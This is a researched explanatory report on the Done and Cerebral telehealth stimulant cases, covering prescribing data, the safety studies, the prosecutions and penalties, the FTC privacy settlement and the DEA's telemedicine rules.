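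New stimulant prescriptions also surged in Ontario, Canada, where American prescribing rules don't apply. *Population-Level Trends in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Medication Prescribing* reports that they grew by 29.2% a year between 2020 and 2023, compared with 7.4% a year between 2015 and 2019. This suggests that much of the American increase could have happened without Cerebral, Done or the DEA's exceptions. Telehealth in general may still have contributed, because Canadian doctors also turned to video visits during the pandemic.

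For comparison with Done's output, U.S. pharmacies dispensed about 122.5 million prescriptions for Adderall and its equivalents between 2020 and 2022, about 16.6 million more than if the number had stayed at its 2019 level. The figures are based on *Stimulant Prescription Trends in the United States from 2012* (2024), which the DEA commissioned from IQVIA. It draws on records covering about 94% of retail pharmacy transactions and estimates the rest.

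Done's 37 million pills amount to about 620,000 prescriptions at 60 pills each, or 1.2 million at 30 pills each. If Done issued all of them in those three years, it accounted for 0.5% to 1% of the national total and 4% to 7% of the increase. Its true contribution to the increase was probably smaller, since some of its patients would otherwise have found another prescriber.

A company responsible for 4–7% of the growth in demand could have worsened the national Adderall shortage that began in 2022, but it could not have caused the shortage by itself. Some people blamed telehealth. Axios' *Telehealth didn't drive up ADHD prescriptions at large health centers* (2023) reports that by August 2023, federal regulators attributed the shortage to increased prescribing and to manufacturers that had not produced their full quotas.

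Telehealth's overall share of prescribing is harder to establish. IQVIA linked about 0.3% of new stimulant prescriptions to a telemedicine visit before March 2020, over 10% in April 2020, and just under 6% in 2023. It identified these visits by looking for an insurance claim in the 14 days before the patient filled the prescription. A patient who paid Done's monthly fee by card would have left no such claim, so IQVIA probably counted most of Done's prescriptions in its totals but missed many of the telemedicine visits behind them. Researchers who published a separate analysis in *JAMA Network Open* acknowledged a similar gap, in that their data did not capture prescriptions from companies that sell directly to patients (HCPLive, 2024).

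### Is it riskier to start a stimulant by video?

Several research teams have compared patients who started stimulants by video with patients who started in person. None assigned patients randomly, so the groups may have differed from the outset.

The largest of these studies, by Joanne Constantin and colleagues, appears in the University of Michigan's *Does getting ADHD drugs via telehealth increase addiction risk?* The researchers used private insurance and Medicaid records for 77,153 people aged 12 to 64 who started a stimulant in 2021, more than 21,000 of them through telehealth. They looked for new diagnoses of substance use disorder, the clinical term for addiction and related problems, over the following year.

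Vinod Rao and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital followed 7,944 patients in one Boston health system who received a first stimulant prescription between March 2020 and August 2023. Nonacs (2025) summarises the results in *Telehealth Prescribing of ADHD Medications*. Rao's team compared patients by whether they had ever met their prescriber in person and, separately, by how the visit for the first prescription took place.

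| Later diagnosis and comparison | Telehealth | In person | After adjusting for other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any substance use disorder, by how treatment began (University of Michigan) | 3.7% | 3.2% | No difference overall, but higher risk at ages 26–34 |
| Any substance use disorder, by whether the patient had met the prescriber (Nonacs) | 6.0% | 5.4% | No significant difference |
| Any substance use disorder, by type of first-prescription visit (Nonacs) | 6.7% | 4.2% | No significant difference |
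| Stimulant use disorder, by type of first-prescription visit (Nonacs) | 0.4% | 0.05% | About six times the odds |

The result in the last row is based on only 17 patients in the telehealth group and two in the other, out of nearly 4,000 in each. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.34 to 28.46, so the true difference could be slight or very large. Rao's team suspected that patients who chose video differed in ways the records did not show. They also found no added risk among patients who had never met their prescriber in person, which is evidence against the idea that video itself is dangerous.

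A survey of 63,795 adults supports their suspicion. HMP Global Learning Network's *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing and Substance Misuse Risk* reports that people who had used telehealth had 25% to 46% higher odds of misusing prescription opioids, sedatives or stimulants. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for earlier misuse.

Medical records probably miss a lot of harm, because they contain only what a clinician diagnosed. In national surveys from 2021 and 2022, 25.3% of adults who used prescription stimulants reported misusing them, and 9.0% met the definition of a stimulant use disorder, according to epocrates' *Rising concerns over prescription stimulant misuse among U.S. adults* (2025). Those figures include people who took pills prescribed to someone else, so they are not directly comparable with the Boston ones. Still, the gap between 9% and less than half a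 percent suggests that many cases are never recorded.

Undercounting makes Done especially hard to judge. A patient who goes a year without seeing a Done clinician is unlikely to get a new diagnosis from one, however badly things are going. A study based on Done's own charts might therefore have found few addicted patients and made the company look safe.

Neither study is about companies like Done. The Boston patients belonged to an academic health system, whose doctors had access to records and colleagues. The Michigan team sorted patients by their visits in insurance data, which would probably exclude anyone who paid a subscription. Alisa Busch and colleagues found that patients who started a stimulant by telemedicine were more likely to have a follow-up visit than those who started in person, according to Psychiatric News' *Adult Stimulant Initiations Via Telemedicine Found to Rise at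 Height of Pandemic*. Done, however, designed its clinicians' pay to discourage follow-up visits. The research is fairly good evidence that a careful clinician can start a stimulant by video without adding much risk, but it doesn't show that the same is true at a company that discourages care afterwards.

### The patients who needed a prescriber

Telepsychiatry startups grew partly because getting treatment for adult ADHD was slow and difficult. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults* (Staley, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a late 2023 CDC survey that 15.5 million American adults had a current ADHD diagnosis. More than half of them were diagnosed as adults, and 36.5% had received no treatment in the previous year. These estimates come from only 444 people who reported having ADHD, drawn from panels with low response rates,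 but the unmet need would be large even if the estimates were off by a wide margin.

Researchers associate untreated ADHD with car accidents and other injuries, drug and alcohol problems, and suicide. The disorder also makes it harder to get care, which can require phoning several clinics, waiting months and turning up on the right day. Video appointments remove some of these obstacles and help most in places with few psychiatrists. A group of ADHD specialists whom Staley and colleagues cite concluded that wider access through telehealth was worth the risks.

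Video appointments were also common well beyond the two startups. In the same survey, 46% of adults with ADHD had used telehealth for it at some point, and 8.9%, or about 1.4 million people, had received their diagnosis entirely that way. Even if Done had diagnosed all of its roughly 100,000 patients, they would make up only about 7% of that group.

Evidence on the quality of ordinary telepsychiatry is encouraging but incomplete. *Mental Health Providers' Challenges and Solutions in Prescribing Over Telemedicine* refers to growing evidence of good outcomes when clinicians prescribe psychiatric drugs remotely. In a 2023 study described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Telehealth prescribers are not more lax about giving patients anxiety, ADHD medication*, clinicians prescribed ADHD drugs within 30 days of diagnosis at similar rates by video and in person. But similar rates don't prove the diagnoses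 were equally accurate. The United States also had no clinical guidelines for adult ADHD when Danielson and colleagues wrote in 2023, so researchers lacked an agreed standard for judging either kind of visit.

Some patients of Cerebral and Done must have benefited. Stimulants work for many people with ADHD, and some of Done's customers almost certainly had it. But no study seems to have re-examined either firm's patients to find out how many had ADHD or whether they improved.

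### June 2024

The Justice Department announced its charges against He and Brody on June 13, 2024. That afternoon the CDC sent doctors and public health officials across the country a health advisory, *Disrupted Access to Prescription Stimulant Medications Could Increase Risk of Injury* (2024), which warned that as many as 30,000 to 50,000 adults across all 50 states could lose access to treatment. The advisory did not name the company, but *CDC Issues HAN Health Advisory Following DOJ Indictment of Digital Health Provider* (O'Brien, 2024) identified it as Done.

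The CDC mainly feared that patients would turn to the illegal market. Counterfeit Adderall can contain fentanyl, an opioid that is lethal in very small amounts, and DEA laboratories had found a potentially lethal dose in seven of every ten pills seized from illegal sellers. The CDC therefore advised clinicians to prescribe naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, to any patient who had trouble getting a stimulant.

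Although 50,000 patients are only about 0.3% of the 16.5 million Americans who received a stimulant in 2023, few enough for the health system to absorb in theory, each had to find a clinician willing to take on a Schedule II prescription before the pills ran out, and then a pharmacy with the drug in stock. Both were scarce. In the CDC's survey the previous autumn, 71.5% of adults taking stimulants had struggled to fill a prescription because the drug was unavailable.

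Done's poor care probably made its patients harder to transfer. A new doctor would want to see how the previous one had reached the diagnosis, but a short first visit followed by months of automatic refills leaves little record of that. The doctor would have to start the diagnosis again, with a patient who might be days from running out of medication. Some of these patients needed their treatment to continue without a break, while others needed someone to stop the drug or treat an addiction to it. The CDC's advice covered both groups, but a doctor could not tell them apart without the kind of examination that Done had cut short.

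Patients of other telehealth services were also at risk. The CDC told pharmacists that the indictment "should not result in universal refusals" of telehealth prescriptions. After the verdict, Lesaca reported that pharmacies around the country had begun turning away prescriptions from digital-only services, including those of patients who had done nothing wrong.

How much of the feared harm occurred is unknown. The 2024 indictment charged two executives and did not order Done to close, so the CDC was estimating how many patients might be affected, not how many had lost treatment. The CDC acknowledged in its advisory that the actual impact was unknown, and there seems to be no later count of injuries or overdoses among Done's patients.

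The danger was still real, because closing even a bad provider can injure the patients who rely on it. Users who lose a chatbot face the same danger. The risk is greatest where the provider has grown by serving people whom other services turned away or kept waiting. That is a reason to arrange replacement care before acting, but not to leave such a company alone, since every month of delay would have meant more prescriptions for people whom no clinician had examined. In June 2024 the government had a warning ready within hours, but it advised patients to call their family doctor or the number on their insurance card.

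## What did prosecutors have to prove, and what did the punishments amount to?

Federal prosecutors can charge doctors under the same statute they use against drug dealers, the Controlled Substances Act. It makes it a crime to "knowingly or intentionally" distribute a controlled drug unless the law authorises it. Registered clinicians are authorised to prescribe these drugs, but only for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice.

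The limits of authorised prescribing are vague, and for years courts disagreed about what a doctor had to know to be guilty. Some allowed a conviction if the doctor had strayed far enough from accepted practice, whatever the doctor believed. The Supreme Court settled the question in June 2022 in *Ruan v. United States*, an appeal by two doctors convicted of unlawful prescribing. It held that "knowingly or intentionally" applies to the lack of authorisation as well as to the act of prescribing. Once defendants produce evidence that they were authorised to prescribe, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they knew they were acting without authorisation or intended to do so.

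A psychiatrist commits this crime by writing a prescription knowing that it has no medical purpose. One who rushes an assessment and sincerely but wrongly concludes that the patient has ADHD has therefore not committed it, but may face a malpractice suit or lose their licence. Jurors can infer knowledge from the circumstances, and the more unreasonable a doctor's claimed belief, the less likely they are to accept that the doctor held it.

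### Proving what executives knew

Prosecutors chose four prescriptions, written between October 2020 and October 2022, for the distribution counts against Done's executives. David Brody signed two of them and two other clinicians signed the rest, according to the Justice Department. Ruthia He signed none, because she was not a clinician.

Two general rules of criminal law allowed prosecutors to charge her anyway. Someone who deliberately helps another person commit a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out, and people who agree to commit a crime are guilty of conspiracy. Under either rule, prosecutors had to show that she knew what kind of prescriptions Done was producing.

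Her obvious answer was that she ran a technology company and left the medicine to licensed professionals. Done had said much the same in public. This argument is more plausible from a founder without medical training than from a psychiatrist, since the founder may not know what a proper ADHD assessment involves.

Prosecutors responded with evidence about how Done worked. Lawful clinics also use subscriptions, short appointments and automatic refill requests, none of which is a crime. But He had decided how long clinicians could spend with patients and what they earned for it, so she could not easily claim that their prescribing had nothing to do with her. Her own messages explained some of these decisions, including one in which she wrote that the purpose of refusing to pay for follow-up visits was to discourage them. Without that message, the policy might have looked like crude cost-cutting.

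The prosecution also had evidence that both executives understood the legal risk. Clinical leaders had warned them, and He had joked about the first arrest. Brody acknowledged that Done's practices were "on the edge" of the law and compared its clinicians to Santa Claus handing out candy, according to the DEA. Brody also told her that his dream job would let him earn money without ever seeing or talking to patients. He never opened the records of 6,559 people, so he could hardly claim an honest medical opinion about whether they needed the drug.

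Prosecutors also used the executives' reaction to bad publicity as evidence. In March 2022, national media reported that ADHD drugs were too easy to get online. On May 4, news broke that a grand jury had subpoenaed another telehealth company, evidently Cerebral, which announced the same day that it would stop writing new prescriptions for ADHD drugs. Prosecutors alleged that Done carried on even though its leaders knew all this and knew that some of its own members had overdosed and died. After those warnings, the executives could not credibly claim that nobody had raised the problem.

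Before the trial, Ruthia He asked the court to dismiss the charges. Judge Charles Breyer refused in January 2025, finding that the indictment gave her adequate notice of the charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Telehealth Founder Fails to Beat ADHD Drug Charges Ahead of Trial* (2025). Breyer added that his ruling did not affect what prosecutors would have to prove to a jury. After the verdict, Brody's lawyer, Valery Nechay, said that Brody had worked to widen access to ADHD treatment, "did not intend to do anything unlawful" and had become a scapegoat. Under *Ruan*, a lack of intent would be a complete defence to the drug charges, but the jury did not accept that Brody lacked it.

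*When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking*, by two lawyers at the firm AGG, concludes that a licensed clinician's signature on every prescription may no longer be enough to protect a telehealth company. It describes the Done case as the first to charge telehealth executives with drug trafficking because of how their platform was designed and run. It also cites the recent convictions of executives behind DMERx, an internet platform that generated doctors' orders for things patients did not need.

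Their warning is sensible, but the Done verdict is of little help in judging milder cases. Juries do not give reasons, and this one heard about refills for dead patients as well as pay formulas, so we cannot tell whether the design alone would have persuaded the jurors.

Prosecutors could use the same kind of evidence against a chatbot company, whose managers also set targets and write messages about them. But they would need to charge a different crime, because the drug-trafficking statute applies to controlled substances, not conversations.

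### From arrest to sentence

Federal agents arrested He and Brody in June 2024. A jury in San Francisco convicted them both on November 18, 2025 (DEA, 2025). A month later, a grand jury indicted Done Global and Mindful Mental Wellness, a Florida medical practice.

| Charge | Ruthia He | David Brody | Done Global | Mindful Mental Wellness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to distribute controlled substances | Convicted | Convicted | Charged | Charged |
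| Distribution, four counts | Convicted | Convicted | Charged | Not charged |
| Conspiracy to commit health care fraud | Convicted | Convicted | Charged | Not charged |
| Conspiracy to obstruct justice | Convicted | Charged, no conviction reported | Charged | Not charged |

The health care fraud count concerned what Done told insurers to get them to pay for members' pills. It was probably easier to prove than the drug counts, because jurors only had to decide whether the executives had agreed to deceive insurers about matters such as urine tests, not what good psychiatric practice looks like. The false claims also supported the drug charges, because someone who makes up careful procedures to satisfy an insurer presumably knows that a legitimate clinic would have them.

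The obstruction count covered He's conduct during the investigation. After a grand jury subpoenaed Done in September 2022, she told employees to discuss sensitive business on Signal and WhatsApp, turned on disappearing messages and deleted documents. She also moved operations to China. In February 2023, agents stopped her on her way to a flight to Hong Kong and took her passport. Four months later she secretly obtained a Chinese travel document, which eventually led a court to detain her before trial.

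Each executive faced up to 20 years in prison, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done convicted in Adderall fraud scheme*. On July 7, 2026, Judge Breyer sentenced He, the founder, to six years and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million. She received the longer sentence even though she had signed no prescriptions and Brody had signed a very large number. Her obstruction conviction and her control of the company probably explain much of the difference, though this is an inference and not the judge's stated reasoning.

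The government's figures shrank between the verdict and the sentencing. Officials first described a scheme involving $100 million, more than 40 million pills and about $14 million in insurance payments. When the IRS announced the sentences, it put the figures at $90 million, more than 37 million pills and about $12.3 million. The DEA still used $100 million in its headline that day, and one official it quoted still cited 40 million pills. The lower figures are safer to use, and the operation was very large even by those figures.

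Prosecutors allege that Done Global set up Mindful Mental Wellness, a Florida practice, to get around pharmacies that had blocked Done's prescriptions. If convicted, each company could face a penalty of up to twice the proceeds of the drug offences, according to the Justice Department. Based on $100 million in revenue, the theoretical maximum for Done would be around $200 million, but a court can collect only what a company still has, and prosecutors say that Ruthia He transferred millions of dollars to China. Both companies are presumed innocent, and neither the DEA nor the IRS mentioned any outcome of their cases when the executives were sentenced.

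Nechay said after the verdict that Brody might appeal, but neither agency mentioned an appeal in July 2026. The evidence of what the defendants knew would be a natural point to challenge in an appeal, particularly for He, whose conviction on the four distribution counts rests on prescriptions that other people signed.

### Cerebral's agreement

Cerebral never went to trial. In November 2024 it signed a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to charge a company that admits certain facts and accepts conditions. The company accepted that its conduct amounted to "potential violations of law", namely attempted distribution of controlled substances. Prosecutors bringing an attempt charge would not have had to prove that any particular patient had received a stimulant illegitimately.

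The U.S. Department of Justice required Cerebral to hand over $3,652,000 within seven days. It also set a fine of $2,922,000, roughly the same sum less a 20% discount for cooperation. Cerebral said it could not pay the fine and supplied supporting documents. Prosecutors agreed to defer the fine for the 30 months of the agreement, and then to waive it unless the company's finances had materially improved. The agreement runs until about May 2027, and prosecutors can extend it by up to a year.

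In return, Cerebral must cooperate with investigators and may not publicly contradict the facts it admitted. It also promised never to prescribe controlled substances again. If it breaks the agreement, prosecutors can charge it and use its admissions as evidence, which would leave it little to argue at trial.

Prosecutors did not appoint an independent monitor to check that the company kept its promises. They considered one unnecessary because Cerebral had already changed its practices and stopped prescribing controlled drugs. That was reasonable for stimulants, which Cerebral no longer prescribed. But Cerebral still treated patients by subscription, and a monitor might have checked whether new targets were affecting their care in other ways. The former chief medical officer, who had been responsible for both prescribing targets, was still chief executive when the company signed the agreement.

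Because a company can sometimes escape a settlement by selling its business, Cerebral has to tell prosecutors at least 30 days before any major sale or merger. It also has to write its obligations into the contract so that they bind the buyer, or the deal is void. If Cerebral dissolves and sells off its assets, however, a buyer could acquire parts of the business without inheriting the ban on controlled drugs, although Cerebral would still have to preserve its records for investigators.

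The agreement is unclear about whether it protects individuals. On the first page, prosecutors promise not to charge Cerebral or its employees, officers and directors over the conduct the company disclosed. Several pages later, a clause denies protection to any individual, whatever their connection to the company. Because the later clause addresses the point directly, Cerebral's former chief executive, Kyle Robertson, probably could not have relied on the agreement if prosecutors had charged him.

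The Federal Trade Commission brought a civil suit against Robertson, but no criminal charge against him appears to have become public, and prosecutors have not explained why. *Ruan* would have made a criminal case against him harder to prove than the one against Ruthia He. Robertson had argued in writing for stimulants on medical grounds, and a jury might have believed he meant it. Cerebral's clinicians also examined their patients, and its 95% prescribing target covered every kind of drug, including ones that the Controlled Substances Act doesn't restrict.

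A company can therefore push its clinicians quite hard without giving prosecutors a strong case against any one executive, as long as the people involved believed, or could say they believed, that more patients should have the treatment. But the legal standard only partly explains the gap between the two outcomes. Cerebral's conduct was less extreme than Done's, and Cerebral cooperated, while Done's founder, Ruthia He, destroyed evidence.

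### Did the penalties exceed the gains?

If prosecutors waive the fine, Cerebral will have given back roughly the extra revenue it earned from stimulant patients and paid nothing more as punishment. A company that expected this would risk little by breaking the law, because it might never be caught, and if it were, it would end up about where it started.

With the fine included, Cerebral would owe $6,574,000, or 1.8 times the forfeited revenue. A company weighing only these sums would still expect to come out ahead if it thought its chance of being caught was below about 56%. The actual deterrent is somewhat stronger, because the forfeiture was based on revenue and the company's profit from those patients must have been smaller.

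It also leaves out the losses that probably hurt Cerebral most. The company had raised $462 million, but by late 2024 it told prosecutors it could not pay $2.9 million. It had lost its ADHD business and presumably spent heavily on lawyers. The end of the pandemic boom in telehealth may have done as much damage as the scandal, and the available figures do not separate the two. Still, Cerebral's case gives other founders more reason to fear losing their company than paying the penalty.

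Done's executives were also fined only $2 million in total, about 2% of the company's $100 million in revenue. Prosecutors had asked in the indictment for the forfeiture of all proceeds, but the DEA and IRS announced only fines and prison terms in July 2026. The six-year prison sentence matters far more than the money to Done's founder, Ruthia He, because she has to serve it herself, whereas investors can absorb a company's fine.

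That sentence came almost six years after the earliest prescription in the indictment, which dated from October 2020. More than four years passed between the first national press reports and the sentencing, including nearly 21 months between the subpoena to Done and the indictment. Complex fraud cases often take this long, and prosecutors had to deal with deleted records and staff in China. But a startup can find its customers, raise several rounds of investment and collapse in less time. A founder under pressure to show growth next quarter may not think much about a trial five years away.

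At Cerebral, at least, the threat of prosecution brought changes before any penalty was imposed. The company hired a chief compliance officer in March 2022, as press attention grew. It announced the end of new ADHD prescriptions on the day its subpoena became public, and dismissed Robertson two weeks later. By October it had stopped prescribing any controlled drugs, two years before it paid anything. At Done, prosecutors alleged that news of the same subpoena led executives to start destroying evidence. Done had much more to lose by stopping because it sold little besides stimulant treatment, while Cerebral had other services to fall back on.

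### How the cases came to light

Journalists played a large part in these cases. According to Fierce Healthcare, articles in *The Wall Street Journal* about clinicians who felt pressured to prescribe set off the investigation of Done. At Cerebral, senior staff cited the newspaper's inquiries when they warned Robertson that his pursuit of growth could destroy the company. The articles depended on clinicians who were willing to talk. The DEA could see prescriptions but would have had more trouble learning about the pay formula or the manager's phone call behind them.

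Both investigations relied on what the companies had written down. Much of the case against Cerebral rested on its own system of targets. At Done, Ruthia He deleted a great deal, but enough survived to convict her, and the deletions led to another count. Managers could learn from this to keep better records and listen to warnings, as the AGG lawyers advise, but they could also learn never to put a motive in writing. An executive who never had would have nothing to delete and, under *Ruan*, would be considerably harder to convict.

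## What did regulators, pharmacies and advertising platforms do?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, could act against Cerebral without proving that anyone had written an improper prescription. Its case, which the Justice Department filed in a Florida federal court in April 2024, concerned what Cerebral had told customers about their data and their right to cancel.

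### Patient data and the cancel button

Cerebral advertised "safe, secure, and discreet" care, but its website contained tracking pixels, pieces of code that report a visitor's activity to an outside company. In 2022, reporters from the news site The Markup and the health publication STAT found that a pixel in Cerebral's sign-up questionnaire sent people's answers about their mental health to Meta, along with details that could identify them. According to the FTC, Cerebral shared the data of nearly 3.2 million people with companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok, partly to target its advertising. The reporters found similar sharing on 49 of the 50 telehealth websites they examined.

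The FTC also alleged that Cerebral was careless with patients' information. The company mailed more than 6,000 patients promotional postcards, without envelopes, that appeared to reveal their diagnosis. For much of 2021, former employees could still open patients' records, and patients who logged in at the same time sometimes saw one another's files.

Customers could supposedly "cancel anytime", but they had to go through several steps, often over several days, while Cerebral kept charging them. The company introduced a simpler cancellation button in April 2020. According to the complaint, cancellations rose, and after two weeks the chief executive, Kyle Robertson, had the button removed. Some of the rise may have come from a backlog of customers who had already been trying to leave. Still, if the allegation is true, Cerebral was putting retention ahead of its customers' wishes well before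 stimulants offered another way to keep them.

The government relied on three laws. The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, but it generally doesn't allow a fine for a first violation. Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), companies selling online subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels must explain the terms clearly, get consent before charging, and offer a simple way to cancel. The Opioid Addiction Recovery Fraud Prevention Act of 2018 forbids deception in addiction treatment, which Cerebral also offered. Courts can impose civil penalties under ROSCA and the opioid law, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

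Cerebral agreed to pay nearly $5.1 million in partial refunds and a $10 million penalty, but the government suspended all but $2 million of the penalty because the company couldn't afford it. The reduced penalty comes to about 63 cents for each person whose data Cerebral allegedly shared. The refunds and reduced penalty together were still almost twice what Cerebral later forfeited to criminal prosecutors.

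The proposed order, which needed a judge's approval to take effect, would also permanently bar Cerebral from using personal or health information for most advertising. According to Inside Privacy, this ban is broader than those in earlier FTC orders because it covers identifiers such as a device's IP address. Cerebral would have to delete most data it had not collected for treatment, payment or running the service, unless the customer agreed to let it keep the data. It would also have to delete any models or tools built from that data, so it could not keep an advertising system trained on patient records it had erased.

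The order required Cerebral to let customers leave easily, but it did not deal with prescribing or stop the company from setting retention targets for its managers.

### Robertson's next company

The settlement bound Cerebral but not Robertson, who refused to settle. In May 2022, the month Cerebral dismissed him, he founded another telehealth company, Zealthy, later renamed Gronk. Two years later the government added Zealthy, its affiliated medical practice, Bruno Health, and its medical director, German Echeverry, to the lawsuit.

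The Justice Department's *United States Sues Telehealth Providers and Executives for Unfair and Deceptive Conduct* summarises new allegations that closely resemble the old ones. Zealthy allegedly billed people for charges they had not knowingly agreed to, ignored their requests to cancel and shared their sensitive data. The government also accused Robertson and another former Cerebral executive, Alex Martelli, of having Cerebral employees pose as patients and post positive reviews.

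In September 2026, more than two years after the government added Zealthy to the case, the FTC still listed it as pending. This was despite a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial: the government has to show only that its allegations are more likely true than not. If they are true, an order against the first company would not have protected customers of the second. That is a good reason to pursue founders personally, even when their company has already settled.

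### How a temporary exception lasted seven years

The DEA suspended the in-person requirement with two letters in March 2020, and it has been trying to replace them since 2023.

| Extension issued | Flexibilities extended to |
|---|---|
| May 10, 2023 | November 11, 2023, or a year later for existing patients |
| October 10, 2023 | December 31, 2024 |
| November 19, 2024 | December 31, 2025 |
| December 31, 2025 | December 31, 2026 |
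| December 2, 2026, as part of the permanent rule | August 15, 2027 |

In March 2023 the DEA and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed making some of the flexibilities permanent. They received 38,369 public comments, many asking for changes, and extended the flexibilities instead.

The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 had already given the DEA another option, which was to create a "special registration" for clinicians who prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never met in person. The DEA had left this option unused for years, and in its 2023 proposal it rejected the idea as too burdensome for clinicians and patients, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The DEA then reportedly drafted a stricter rule, which it never published. JD Supra's *DEA Announces Three New Telemedicine Rules* describes a draft that would have required an in-person visit for any Schedule II drug.

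In January 2025 the agency returned to special registration. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2025) proposed one registration for clinicians prescribing drugs in Schedules III to V, a second for specialists who also prescribed Schedule II drugs, and a third for online platforms. The proposal would eventually have required clinicians to check the prescription databases of all 50 states. Clinicians prescribing Schedule II drugs would have had to be in the same state as the patient and issue no more than half of their Schedule II prescriptions by telemedicine.

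Telehealth companies and psychiatrists both lobbied against the plan. The American Psychiatric Association warned that the 50% cap "could lead to significant disruptions in patient care", according to Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth* (2026). The cap would have ended the business model of Cerebral and Done, but it would also have stopped careful psychiatrists who work only by video, because they write every prescription that way.

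The final rule, DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the cap, the same-state requirement and the registration of platforms. The DEA also concluded that checking all 50 databases was not feasible. Clinicians must instead check the databases of the patient's state, their own state, any state that shares data with either, and any other state where they have reason to think the patient might fill the prescription.

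For stimulants, clinicians will need the second, "advanced" registration. Kuntz (2026), in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*, lists the seven eligible specialties, including psychiatry, paediatrics and neurology. Nurse practitioners qualify if they are certified in the specialty or have an agreement with a registered physician. Clinicians must also register with the DEA for each state where they have patients, at $55 a state every three years.

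The existing flexibilities continue until August 15, 2027, and clinicians who have applied by then can carry on while they wait for a decision. The DEA expects to open applications around June 15, which leaves about two months to apply.

### Why the exception was hard to end

By the time the DEA proposed a replacement, many patients depended on the exception. DEA and HHS's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025) cites unpublished data from 258 health organisations, which issued about 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled drugs in 2024. More than 7 million of these, around 16%, went to patients the prescriber had not first examined in person.

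The agencies feared what they called a "telemedicine cliff", and they had a recent example. When separate telehealth rules for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, lapsed on September 30, 2025, telemedicine visits in its traditional plan fell by 24% in 17 days. Those rules cover what Medicare pays for, not what doctors may prescribe, so the comparison is loose. But patients on a controlled drug would have been less able than most to wait. Each extension avoided the cliff but also let more patients start treatment by video, so more people would have lost care if the rules had lapsed at the next deadline.

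The procedure also made it easier to delay. The DEA could relax the requirement by letter in an emergency, and it issued the fourth extension without first asking for public comment. To make a permanent rule, it had to publish a proposal and respond to the thousands of people who objected. The agencies did finish a separate, less contentious rule in January 2025, which lets patients start buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, with a six-month supply after a telephone consultation.

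The in-person requirement was also badly suited to the problem. After a single examination, even for an unrelated complaint, a clinician can prescribe remotely for years. Restoring the requirement would have slowed Done's growth but not stopped its automatic refills. It would also have placed the same burden on clinics that saw their patients regularly.

### Would the new rule have stopped Done?

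The DEA's rule probably would not have stopped Done by itself. David Brody was a psychiatrist, so he could have applied for the advanced registration. Done's uncertified nurse practitioners would have needed an agreement with a registered physician, but Brody could have filled that role. At $55 each, registrations for all 50 states would cost a clinician $2,750 every three years, too little to deter a company of Done's size. The rule sets no new limit on the number of patients, which Cardillo (2026) welcomes in *ATA ACTION APPLAUDS LANDMARK DEA FINAL RULE*, written for the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association. Registering clinicians also doesn't stop a company from paying them only for prescriptions.

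Other parts of the rule could help. Checking databases in more states could catch more patients who get stimulants from several clinicians. From January 2028, pharmacies must report the prescriptions they fill under the new registrations. Those reports might alert the DEA to a single doctor signing prescriptions for thousands of people. Clinicians don't have to start reporting until 2032.

The DEA's abandoned proposal to register telehealth platforms came closest to addressing the cause of the trouble. Ruthia He controlled Done's clinical policies but needed no DEA registration because she wasn't a clinician. Platform registration would have let the DEA revoke the company's own registration. The agency has dropped the proposal only "at this time", but it has published no plan to revive it.

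### The pharmacies and platforms that refused

The first refusals came in April 2022, when Walmart and CVS stopped filling Adderall prescriptions from Cerebral and other telehealth companies, according to a copy of a May 2022 Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. The article also reports that Truepill, Cerebral's preferred mail-order pharmacy, stopped filling Cerebral's prescriptions for controlled drugs in early May. Cerebral announced in the same few days that it would stop writing new ADHD prescriptions, just as its subpoena became public, so it is impossible to say how much the pharmacies influenced that decision.

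Meta and TikTok had by then removed Cerebral advertisements that linked ADHD to obesity, for being misleading. This step was narrower than the pharmacies' because it concerned particular claims and not the company's care, so a careless clinic could still have advertised honestly. The platforms also had mixed interests, since telehealth firms were paying them for advertising and both companies received data from Cerebral's trackers.

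When national pharmacy chains began blocking Done's prescriptions over safety concerns, the company's executives falsely claimed to have strong compliance measures, according to the DEA. Ruthia He then created Mindful Mental Wellness to get round the blocks. A pharmacy that refuses prescriptions from one company may not recognise the same business under another name. The 2025 proposal would have made this harder by requiring prescriptions arranged through a registered platform to carry the platform's number.

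On December 15, 2022, seven months after Truepill had stopped filling stimulant prescriptions, the DEA (2022) served it with an order to show cause, the first step towards revoking a pharmacy's permission to handle controlled drugs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *DEA alleges startup Truepill illegally dispensed Adderall, prescription stimulants*, Truepill had filled more than 72,000 prescriptions for controlled drugs in two years, and 60% of them, about 43,000, were for stimulants.

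In a November 2023 settlement, Truepill accepted responsibility for running an unregistered online pharmacy, dispensing Schedule II drugs beyond a 90-day limit, and filling prescriptions written by people without the required licences (DEA, 2023). It also agreed to train its pharmacists and accept four years of closer supervision. Each violation is visible in a pharmacy's paperwork, so the DEA did not need to show that a patient had been misdiagnosed, which a pharmacist would have had little chance of knowing.

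### What the speed cost

Counting from the national press reports of March 2022, the private companies were far quicker than the government.

| Action | Date | Months after March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart and CVS stop filling the firms' Adderall prescriptions | April 2022 | 1 |
| Truepill stops filling prescriptions for controlled drugs | May 2022 | 2 |
| DEA begins its action against Truepill | December 2022 | 9 |
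| DEA settles with Truepill | November 2023 | 20 |
| FTC announces its settlement with Cerebral | April 2024 | 25 |
| DEA publishes its permanent telemedicine rule | December 2026 | 57 |

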